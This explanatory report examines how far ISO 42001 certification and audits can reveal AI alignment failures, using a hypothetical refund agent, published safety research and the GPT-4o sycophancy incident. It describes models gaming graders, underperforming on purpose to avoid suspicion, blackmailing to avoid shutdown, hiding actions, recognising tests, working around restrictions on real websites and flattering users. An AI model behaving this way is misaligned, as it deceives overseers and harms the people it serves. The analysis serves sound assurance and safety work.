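ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification bodies from advising their ISO 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also can't carry out a client's internal audits or recommend specific solutions. These rules protect the auditors' independence, but they also mean that an auditor who finds a poor test may report that it fails a requirement and may not tell the client which test to use instead.

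Each auditor needs 24 hours of relevant training and at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. (The wording could also mean one year in addition to the four.) The team as a whole must know the Annex A controls, machine learning, impact assessment, data quality and bias. NABCB's checklist doesn't list reward hacking or any other alignment failure among the required subjects. During a transition period that can run to the end of 2027, team leaders may count experience of three information security audits in place of three AI audits. Certification bodies can bring in technical experts, who work alongside an auditor.

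Clients can withhold some material from the auditors. Before the audit, the certification body asks whether any relevant information is too sensitive to show, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. It then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. A developer could withhold its training data and still obtain a certificate if the certification body judged the remaining evidence sufficient.

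Companies were buying certificates before the AI-specific rules in ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) gives the timeline. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 on 7 July 2025, about 19 months after ISO 42001. The American accreditation body ANAB had already accredited Schellman for ISO 42001 in September 2024, under earlier and more general requirements. ANAB now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artifical Intelligence Management System (AIMS)*.

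A certificate issued in June 2025 could remain valid until June 2028, although its surveillance audits may follow the newer rules. Tesseract Academy doesn't consider early certificates worthless, and the model and management system behind one aren't necessarily worse. But a buyer has less reason to assume that the auditors knew much about AI. Unaccredited certificates provide even less assurance, because no accreditation body has checked the certifier. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, describes an organisation that claimed to be the first to be certified when ISO and IEC had not yet published the final draft of the standard.

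### What the certificate covers

A certificate has to identify the company, its location, the standard, the expiry date and the scope, meaning the activities, products and services that the management system covers. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to give the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, and to state that it doesn't authorise the company to label products, processes or services.

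According to the AIQI Consortium, the certified organisation can be a single department of a larger one. Suppose the retailer's certificate covers "the operation of customer service AI at the Leeds office". This would include the refund agent if staff in Leeds run it, but not a pricing model built in London. If the retailer bought the underlying model from an AI developer, auditors would check how the retailer manages that supplier, but they wouldn't audit the developer's training process, which shaped the agent's goals.

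Two companies with the same scope may also have excluded different controls. The certificate doesn't list these exclusions, so Tesseract Academy advises buyers to ask for the Statement of Applicability, or at least the list of excluded controls. Buyers can check that they received the right Statement by comparing its version number with the one on the certificate.

Even a full list of controls would describe how a company manages its AI, which is what the certificate covers. DNV, another certification body, describes the value of certification largely in terms of "process governance" in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. The AIQI Consortium suggests that a new company may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that it has suitable policies and procedures. Such a company might have very little evidence of how its AI behaves with real customers.

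Companies that want to certify a product need a different kind of scheme. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, points to ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying products, processes and services. Such a scheme can use an ISO 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work.

### The case for an open-ended standard

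Defenders of ISO 42001 can fairly reply that it gives companies everything they need to deal with alignment failures. Clause 6.1 does not limit which risks a company may consider. If the retailer's objective is to resolve disputes correctly, reward hacking is a risk to that objective and belongs in its risk register. The standard states that the Annex A controls "are not exhaustive" and requires the company to determine whether it needs others. For example, the retailer could check closed tickets against receipts each month or limit how much the agent can refund without approval.

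The company has to include these additional controls in the Statement of Applicability, carry them out, monitor whether they work and consider corrective action if they don't. ISO/IEC 42006 allows auditors to assess controls beyond Annex A and requires them to ensure that the client has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. If the retailer promised a monthly check and stopped after two months, an auditor could record a nonconformity. This gives staff a useful argument for keeping the check when a manager tries to cut it.

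A fixed list of alignment tests would also have serious drawbacks. ISO standards take years to write, and researchers could discover a new kind of failure soon after publication. A company that chooses its own tests can change them as soon as it learns of a new failure. Developers would also know ISO's tests in advance and could train their models to pass them. A model might also recognise the tests and behave differently during them.

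This defence of the standard makes a strong case for control coverage when a company uses Clause 6.1 well. It shows that ISO 42001 permits a serious programme against alignment failures and that a certificate can help to keep one going. But the standard also permits a much weaker programme, so a buyer still has to find out whether a particular company has a serious one.

### When the company sets both the criterion and the test

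Suppose the retailer lists reward hacking in its risk register, described as an agent closing tickets without helping customers. It considers the risk under control if customers reopen no more than 2% of closed tickets within a week, and managers review the reopening rate every month. But the agent has learned to end its conversations by telling customers that its decision is final. Most of them give up, so the rate stays at 1%.

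At stage 2, the auditor finds the risk in the register, the control in the Statement of Applicability and a year of signed reviews with every result inside the limit. ISO 42001 defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". The retailer planned to hold reviews and keep the figure below 2%, and it did both, so the control is effective by this definition. According to a note to the standard's definition of a control, controls may not always have their intended effect, but the retailer's records contain no sign that this one failed to.

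A second retailer faces the same risk but sends 150 randomly chosen tickets a month to staff who don't manage the agent. They compare each ticket with the receipt and the refund policy, and call the customer if the record is unclear. This retailer would probably find the failure within a month or two. Both retailers could satisfy the same clauses and hold identically worded certificates.

A good auditor could tell them apart. Clause 9.1 requires methods that give valid results, and an auditor might ask the first retailer what its reopening figure would be if the agent were discouraging complaints. The retailer would have no good answer. But the auditor needs objective evidence to record a nonconformity, and the clearest evidence would come from customers whom nobody has called. The auditor also has only a few days to cover the whole management system and may have only a year of experience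 with AI. Some auditors would pursue the question anyway, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether the auditor did.

The retailer could also leave reward hacking out of its register. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to ensure that the scope includes all significant risks relevant to the AI system, so an auditor could object if they knew about reward hacking. Otherwise, they would probably compare the controls with the listed risks and find that they matched.

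Some companies will take an alignment failure seriously but have no reliable test for it. If the retailer worried that its agent was only pretending to share its aims, it could record the risk, admit that it had no adequate control and have a manager accept the remaining risk. ISO 42001 allows this as long as the company follows its own risk criteria. The entry would be honest, and the auditor might rightly find no fault with it. A buyer who saw only the certificate wouldn't know that the retailer had accepted the risk.

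## How alignment failures show themselves

When an AI model pursues the wrong goal, the company using it often can't see the evidence. Suppose the retailer's refund agent dismisses customers with valid claims. The customers see unhelpful replies and the retailer sees closed tickets, but only the developer of the underlying model can see which replies were rewarded in training. To judge whether a control could catch the failure, a reader has to find out where the evidence would appear and whether the people who operate the control can access it.

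There are four main kinds of access:

- *Outputs* are what the model writes and does, including its messages, its code and its use of tools. Customers see some of them, and a retailer with good logs sees nearly all of its own agent's.
- *Reasoning traces* are the text that many models write before they answer. Developers can read them, and may or may not show them to customers.
- *Training data* includes the examples, tasks and rewards that shaped the model. Hardly anyone outside the developer sees these.
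- *Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who has them can retrain a copy of the model, or run it and measure its *activations*, the values it computes internally on the way to an answer.

The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) divides detection methods along similar lines. External methods probe behaviour, for example by cross-examining a model over many turns, while internal methods analyse activations. Outside evaluators get whatever access the developer grants. An ISO 42001 auditor may sample outputs in a company's logs, but mostly reads the company's own records.

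### How a bad measure produces good scores

Developers train many models with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, a *grader* (usually an automated program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This can include behaviour that scores well without producing the intended result.

Suppose the refund agent's grader counts closed tickets. Early in training, the agent settles 80 of every 100 disputes correctly and closes those 80 tickets. Later, it settles only 60 correctly but closes another 35 by discouraging customers. Its score rises from 80 to 95 even though it settles 20 fewer disputes correctly.

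The developer's reports would show steady improvement because they also count closed tickets. Testing the agent on fresh tickets would show whether it had memorised its training tickets, but if the developer counts closures there too, the agent would score 95 again. Detecting the problem requires a second measure without the same flaw, such as having a person compare tickets with receipts.

Improving the grader helps, but a model can also learn to pursue the grader's score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. Whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-aligned one and earns the same score. More varied training cases may not remove this tendency, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will score well on those too.

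### Reward hacking in outputs and traces

Reward hacking is often the easiest alignment failure to see, because the model has to do something to get the undeserved score. Højmark and colleagues collect several recent cases. When METR, an AI evaluation organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and could do so from the model's submissions without access to its weights.

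Other failures are visible only in the model's reasoning trace. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reviewer who saw only the submitted solution would have found it plausible and slightly flawed.

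Traces don't show everything either. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in training, on tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking. The models discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted it in 39–42%. So in at least 7 of every 100 transcripts, a model acted to please the grader without mentioning it.

The grader used in training may no longer be present once the model is deployed. A retailer deploying the model would see only the habit that the grader encouraged, such as skill at ending conversations.

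### Reward-seeking across one training run

A tester can tell a reward-seeking model from an aligned one only when the grader rewards something different from what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, created such a situation by changing what the models had learned about their grader. They avoided stating in the prompt what the grader rewards, because a capable model may take such a statement as a sign of a test.

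The researchers made two copies of a saved version, or *checkpoint*, of o3 and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, although using it was the way to complete its coding task. The table below gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, based on about 300 runs per figure.

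| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when its documents presented honesty as the way to earn a reward. The left-hand column suggests that the model's honesty had come to depend on what it expected the grader to reward. Without that column, a tester would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

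The swap matters because a model that learns that graders like something might reasonably infer that users like it too. Setting the grader against another party removes that explanation. In a broader experiment, the researchers used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and measured the gap as

logit(*p*₁) − logit(*p*₂), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

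Here *p*₁ is how often the model uses a style when its documents say the grader prefers that style and the other party doesn't, and *p*₂ is how often it does so when they say the reverse. The logit scale keeps the gap from shrinking just because a rate is close to 0 or 100%. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed much less. The growth wasn't uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

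Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers blame that version's training rather than their method. This is plausible, since the unmodified model already favoured the grader, but it leaves some doubt about how reliable the method is on a model whose aims are not already known.

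The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The experiment also required the weights of several checkpoints from one training run, so neither a retailer that buys access to a finished model nor the retailer's auditor could repeat it.

### Goal misgeneralisation in new situations

In a well-known example of goal misgeneralisation, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right instead. Both goals produced the same behaviour while the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, so the error became visible in the agent's outputs only when the coin was somewhere else.

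A tester can therefore detect this failure from outputs alone, if they think of the right situation to test. Training data helps them find it by showing which situations the model was never trained on. A company might be able to list those situations for a system with one narrow job. That is much harder for a general-purpose model, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that ISO 42001 and the related guidance on AI risk mainly address narrow systems.

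Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. It had worked well enough for chatbots, but it didn't carry over to agents that could send emails and act on their own. The researchers could identify the cause because they had the training data and could retrain models with different versions of it.

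Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Companies commonly choose their own names for assistants built on another developer's model, so the developer's test results under the original name may not apply to the retailer's agent.

Knowing everything about the last stage of training may not be enough to predict what a model has learned. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on the earlier documents. A supplier who shows a buyer only the alignment data has therefore left out training data that can affect the model's values.

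### Training on cases that resemble the test

A developer who discovers a failure will naturally train the model on similar cases, which can spoil the test that found it. Kutasov and colleagues measured this with three fictional scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. On average, the model took the harmful option in 22% of runs.

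The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

Training on test-like cases didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour, so someone who saw only this test would wrongly conclude that the problem had almost disappeared. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on test-like cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

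Another set of training data consisted of conversations in which a user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on this set produced the same improvement on the test as the large set of test-like cases, with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of about 85 million. It also produced the best overall result for misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

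This is good evidence that alignment training can generalise, but it also shows how little a single score reveals. Two models could both score about 1% on the three scenarios and differ considerably elsewhere. To interpret the score, a buyer has to ask what the developer trained on and whether anyone tested the model on cases unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues are careful to describe a later model's 0% as performance on the current tests, not a guarantee of safety.

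### Deceptive alignment

In an ordinary test, a deceptively aligned model's outputs would look the same as an aligned model's. Højmark and colleagues describe deceptive alignment as the limiting case of reward-seeking. A model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. Their method doesn't distinguish between these motives, because in both cases the model does what it expects the grader to reward.

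Concealment is the most visible sign of an alignment failure. In simulated deployments, Anthropic observed agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf. An investigator can detect this by comparing the agent's account with an independent record of what it did. But concealing one act doesn't show that a model has a lasting hidden aim. For example, the Claude Mythos model that disguised its score may have done so only to get through that task.

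Reasoning traces can help establish why a model did something harmful. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 leading models in 35 simulated workplaces, running each scenario 25 times. The agent faced a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or take away its tools, and had an opportunity to respond improperly. Rates of misalignment differed by 62 percentage points between the highest and lowest models, with two Gemini models at the top and Claude Sonnet 4.6 near zero. The AI model GPT-5 mini judged the results, so individual cases may be wrong, but judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

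The judge also checked whether each trace showed that the agent had noticed the threat and the opportunity, recognised that using the opportunity would be wrong, and explained its choice. Some agents did harm without showing all four. Zhang and colleagues interpret a fully reasoned harmful act as a failure of values. When the reasoning is only partial, the agent may have lacked ability, or the trace may leave out what drove the decision. An investigator who finds a harmful action and an uninformative trace therefore can't be sure whether it was an alignment failure.

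Access to weights allows stronger tests. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signals in Claude Fable 5 that distinguish training tasks by how easy they are to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that the representation affected what the model did, which a correlation alone wouldn't show.

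Researchers can also test auditing methods on a model whose hidden objective they already know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about what graders supposedly prefer, and it went on to behave accordingly. Teams with different levels of access then searched the model for its hidden objective. However, a method that finds a planted objective may still miss one that developed by accident.

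### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness can make a measured error rate far too low. Suppose the refund agent recognises 80% of trial tickets as fake and handles all of those perfectly, but wrongly rejects 10% of the claims it doesn't recognise as fake. Its measured error rate would be 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. With real customers, the rate would be close to 10%.

Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often stated that it was being tested. The tests involved extreme scenarios, such as attempted murder. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the tests when it didn't mention them. The system card, or safety report, published with the model in October 2025 and quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Haiku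 4.5 was also one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on cases resembling its blackmail test. That training may have made such scenarios easier to recognise, although neither source establishes this.

Anthropic later used an activation monitor to measure a closely related kind of awareness. Højmark and colleagues report that the monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Someone reading only the prompts and traces would have missed all of these cases. The figure is only a rough guide to evaluation awareness, because it comes from training episodes rather than safety tests and such monitors can make mistakes.

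Testers can try to make their scenarios harder to recognize as tests. Zhang and colleagues let agents discover the threat and the opportunity through emails and other tools, without the artificial urgency of earlier tests. This probably helps, but it can't show that no model noticed the test. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated a plain conflict between a grader's preferences and a user's as a test and chose the user's, which would be scored as good alignment. Comparing trials with logs of real use gives a better check, provided the company examines enough of those logs.

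### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic described a series of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and the company's internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
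- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company classed most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

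On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip claiming that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". This looks more like misspecification than deceptive alignment, since the model roughly followed its instructions, which had a gap.

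Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms. That was 81 days after the submission, including the time Anthropic took to find the tip and then report it. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", hadn't noticed the tip because their spam filter, rather than any monitoring of the model, had kept it from investigators. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

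Outside evaluators can find such actions sooner if they run the model themselves and read what it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people or organisations. At that rate, a tester who made five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

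Keeping complete transcripts doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the important ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

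Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although the search relied on one of the company's own models to recognise misbehaviour by others. Few organisations could search on that scale. Transcripts that nobody had read would satisfy ISO 42001's control on event logs (A.6.2.8), and the January transcripts had existed for about seven months before anyone noticed the incident in them.

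### Signs, access and ordinary tests

In the table below, "ordinary tests" means those a company might run before release or in a regular review, such as accuracy checks and scripted trials.

| Failure | Visible sign | Access needed to find it | Ordinary tests it can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High scores despite unfinished work, or attempts to find the grader or hidden tests | Outputs and an independent check of the result; reasoning traces for some concealed cases | Any test that uses the same flawed measure as training, even on fresh cases |
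| Goal misgeneralisation | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation | Outputs from situations where the learned and intended goals differ; training data to identify those situations | Accuracy tests and trials that resemble the training cases |
| Deceptive alignment | Worse behaviour when the model expects no oversight, or concealment such as altered records | Independent records of its actions and reasoning traces, which may reveal it; weights for stronger tests | Behavioural tests during which the model expects oversight, including shutdown rehearsals |
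| Evaluation awareness | Comments that a case looks like a test, or better behaviour in trials than in real use | Reasoning traces if the model mentions it; activations if it doesn't; logs of real use for comparison | Almost any scripted trial, because recognising the trial can improve the score |

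## Testing a mapped control against a real failure

Anyone can test a crosswalk row that pairs an alignment failure with a control by asking whether the evidence an auditor sees under that control would look different if the failure were present. If it would not, the evidence can't show whether the failure is present, however well the company runs the control.

The signed minutes of the retailer's monthly review fail this test because they would look the same whether the refund agent was settling disputes or wearing customers down. If staff had checked closed tickets against receipts, a record of those checks would pass because it would include the wrongly rejected claims.

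Engineers who assess safety-critical systems use a more formal version of this test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue that evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation, which they call the counterclaim. They compare the probability of seeing some evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if *c* is false. One measure they discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

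(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

The score runs from −1 to 1. A score near zero means the evidence barely helps to decide whether the claim is true, and a negative score means it counts against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to start from these probabilities because people usually find it easier to estimate how likely a record is, given some fact about the system, than how likely the fact is, given the record. They don't recommend putting numbers on most evidence. Rough judgements such as "low" and "high" are enough to expose a bad argument.

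Their own example is a tool that decides whether software has passed its tests. The evidence for the tool is that it worked well on the previous version of the software. But the requirements have changed a little, and the old results are no evidence of how the tool handles the new requirements. Without further information, the score is zero. AI developers who update a model every few months face the same problem when they rely on last quarter's test report.

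The question applies to the evidence, not the control itself. A careful design process might well make reward hacking rarer even if its approval forms look the same for good and bad models, but a buyer can't tell from those forms whether the process worked for the model they are buying.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

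OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, which measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is misspecification, because part of the training signal rewarded the model for agreeing with users when OpenAI wanted it to help them.

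The update went through several checks before release. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

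None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease. It launched, and a week later said that doing so had been "the wrong call".

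*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a more specific warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In its own account, OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both versions could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Anyone reading only those results would then have seen the vaguer warning.

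A suitable test was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### What an auditor could have recorded

The following is a thought experiment. OpenAI now maintains an ISO 42001 management system for its consumer and business products and models, and in 2026 the think tank CEPA named it among the holders of ISO 42001 certificates. Neither fact shows that anyone audited the April 2025 release.

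Suppose an auditor had examined four controls on 23 April, the day before the release began, and again on 2 May, when OpenAI published its longer account. The table combines records that OpenAI's accounts imply with records that a company following the controls would normally have.

| Control | Records on 23 April | Records on 2 May | Would the April records have looked different without the failure? |
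|---|---|---|---|
| A.5.2, impact assessment process | A procedure and a completed assessment of ChatGPT | The same, with a clear reason to reassess | No |
| A.6.2.2, requirements and specification | The Model Spec and a description of the update | The same, with a known breach of the Model Spec | No |
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Good offline results, a favourable A/B test, testers' comments and a decision to launch | The same, with an admission that no evaluation tracked sycophancy | Probably only the testers' comments |
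| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | A plan for monitoring and for withdrawing updates | User complaints, an emergency change and a rollback | No |

Annex B's guidance on A.5.2 suggests considering whether a system affects people's psychological well-being, so a conscientious assessor might have written about emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It also suggests defining which changes call for a new assessment, but OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it might not have triggered one. Either way, the auditor would have read an assessment of the product in general, with the same text whichever version OpenAI was about to release.

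A.6.2.2 applies to new systems and "material enhancements", and an auditor and a company could disagree about whether a subtle update is material. If the control applied, it offered the auditor the best chance of finding something useful on 23 April. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and an auditor who asked to see the test for that requirement would have learned that there wasn't one. The auditor could then have asked how the company had ensured, under A.6.2.5, that the update met its requirements.

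That finding would have been equally true of an honest update, so it wouldn't have been evidence that this one was sycophantic. It would have been useful because it might have led someone to run the missing test. Bloomfield and Rushby call a gap like this an *undercutting defeater*, which is a reason to think that the evidence can't support the claim. A *rebutting defeater* is evidence that the claim is false. The testers' unease was a weak rebutting defeater, so OpenAI had both kinds before it launched.

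The favourable result of the A/B test, recorded under A.6.2.4, was a good reason to expect that users would like the update, but it was also slight evidence that the update was sycophantic. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic version is more likely to win such a comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that users prefer an honest update to the old version 60% of the time and a sycophantic one 80% of the time. For the claim that the update is not sycophantic, a win then scores (0.6 − 0.8) / (0.6 + 0.8), or about −0.14.

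The testers' comments were the only April records likely to have differed. Even these were ambiguous, since some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, which can be harmless. ISO 42001 doesn't specify how to weigh a comment like "felt slightly off" against good metrics. A company that recorded the comments, discussed them and launched anyway could have followed its own procedure exactly.

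Outsiders can't easily run the missing test now. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the most recent dated copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI has made available is from November 2024, before the update, and OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### What monitoring and corrective action caught

OpenAI's monitoring worked quickly once the update was in general use. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

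A management system deserves credit for this kind of response, which requires someone to monitor the product, someone with the authority to withdraw it even if users seem to like it, and an older version ready to restore. The guidance in Annex B mentions rollback plans as something a company can document. A developer without these arrangements could easily have taken weeks to respond. The records from that weekend also pass the evidence test, because a sound update wouldn't have led to an emergency change and a rollback.

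Corrective action can improve the next release too. Under Clause 10.2, a company that finds a nonconformity also has to check whether similar ones exist and whether its correction worked. OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, consider an extra testing phase with volunteers, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. An auditor could later check whether it had kept these commitments. If it had, the records for the next update would include a test result that depends on whether the model is sycophantic.

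The rollback is harder to judge. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, including this one. The company didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in maths, science and coding. A log entry confirming a successful rollback would have looked the same whether the restored version was balanced or only less flattering than its successor. Clause 10.2 requires a check for similar nonconformities, and that check should have included running the new sycophancy test on the March version.

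OpenAI had left the March version in use for about a month. Complaints are a good way to detect behaviour that users dislike, such as the April version's excessive flattery, but they are much less reliable when the people at risk are enjoying the conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although their report doesn't establish which version, if any, was responsible in each case. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress, so their logs could have been complete without recording any.

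A claim about monitoring should therefore specify what the monitoring detects and how soon. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the claim that incident monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day", and weighs doubts about the deadline separately from doubts about the ability to detect attacks at all. OpenAI's experience supports a claim that it can notice blatant sycophancy within about three days of release, but not that it can notice the problem before users encounter it or that it would notice a milder case.

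### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are invented to show the difference between weak and strong evidence. None is an estimate for OpenAI or any other company.

Suppose a buyer thinks a model has a 20% chance of having a particular alignment failure, and that auditors find conforming records for 95% of models with the failure and 97% of models without it. The rates differ slightly because careless companies may have both slightly worse records and slightly worse models.

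Among 1,000 such models, 200 have the failure, and 190 of those have conforming records. Of the 800 models without the failure, 776 also have conforming records. That makes 966 models with conforming records, of which 190 have the failure. For a buyer, seeing conforming records therefore lowers the chance that a model has the failure from 20% to about 19.7%.

Suppose someone tests the model directly. The test catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models. 80 faulty models and 760 sound ones pass, so a pass lowers the chance of failure to 80 in 840, or about 9.5%. If faulty models usually recognise the test and behave well during it, the test might catch only 10% of them. Then 180 faulty models pass, and the chance of failure after a pass is 180 in 940, or about 19.1%.

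| Evidence | Probability if the model has the failure | Probability if it doesn't | Kemeny–Oppenheim score for "no failure" | Chance of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming records | 95% | 97% | 0.01 | 19.7% |
| Pass on a model test | 40% | 95% | 0.41 | 9.5% |
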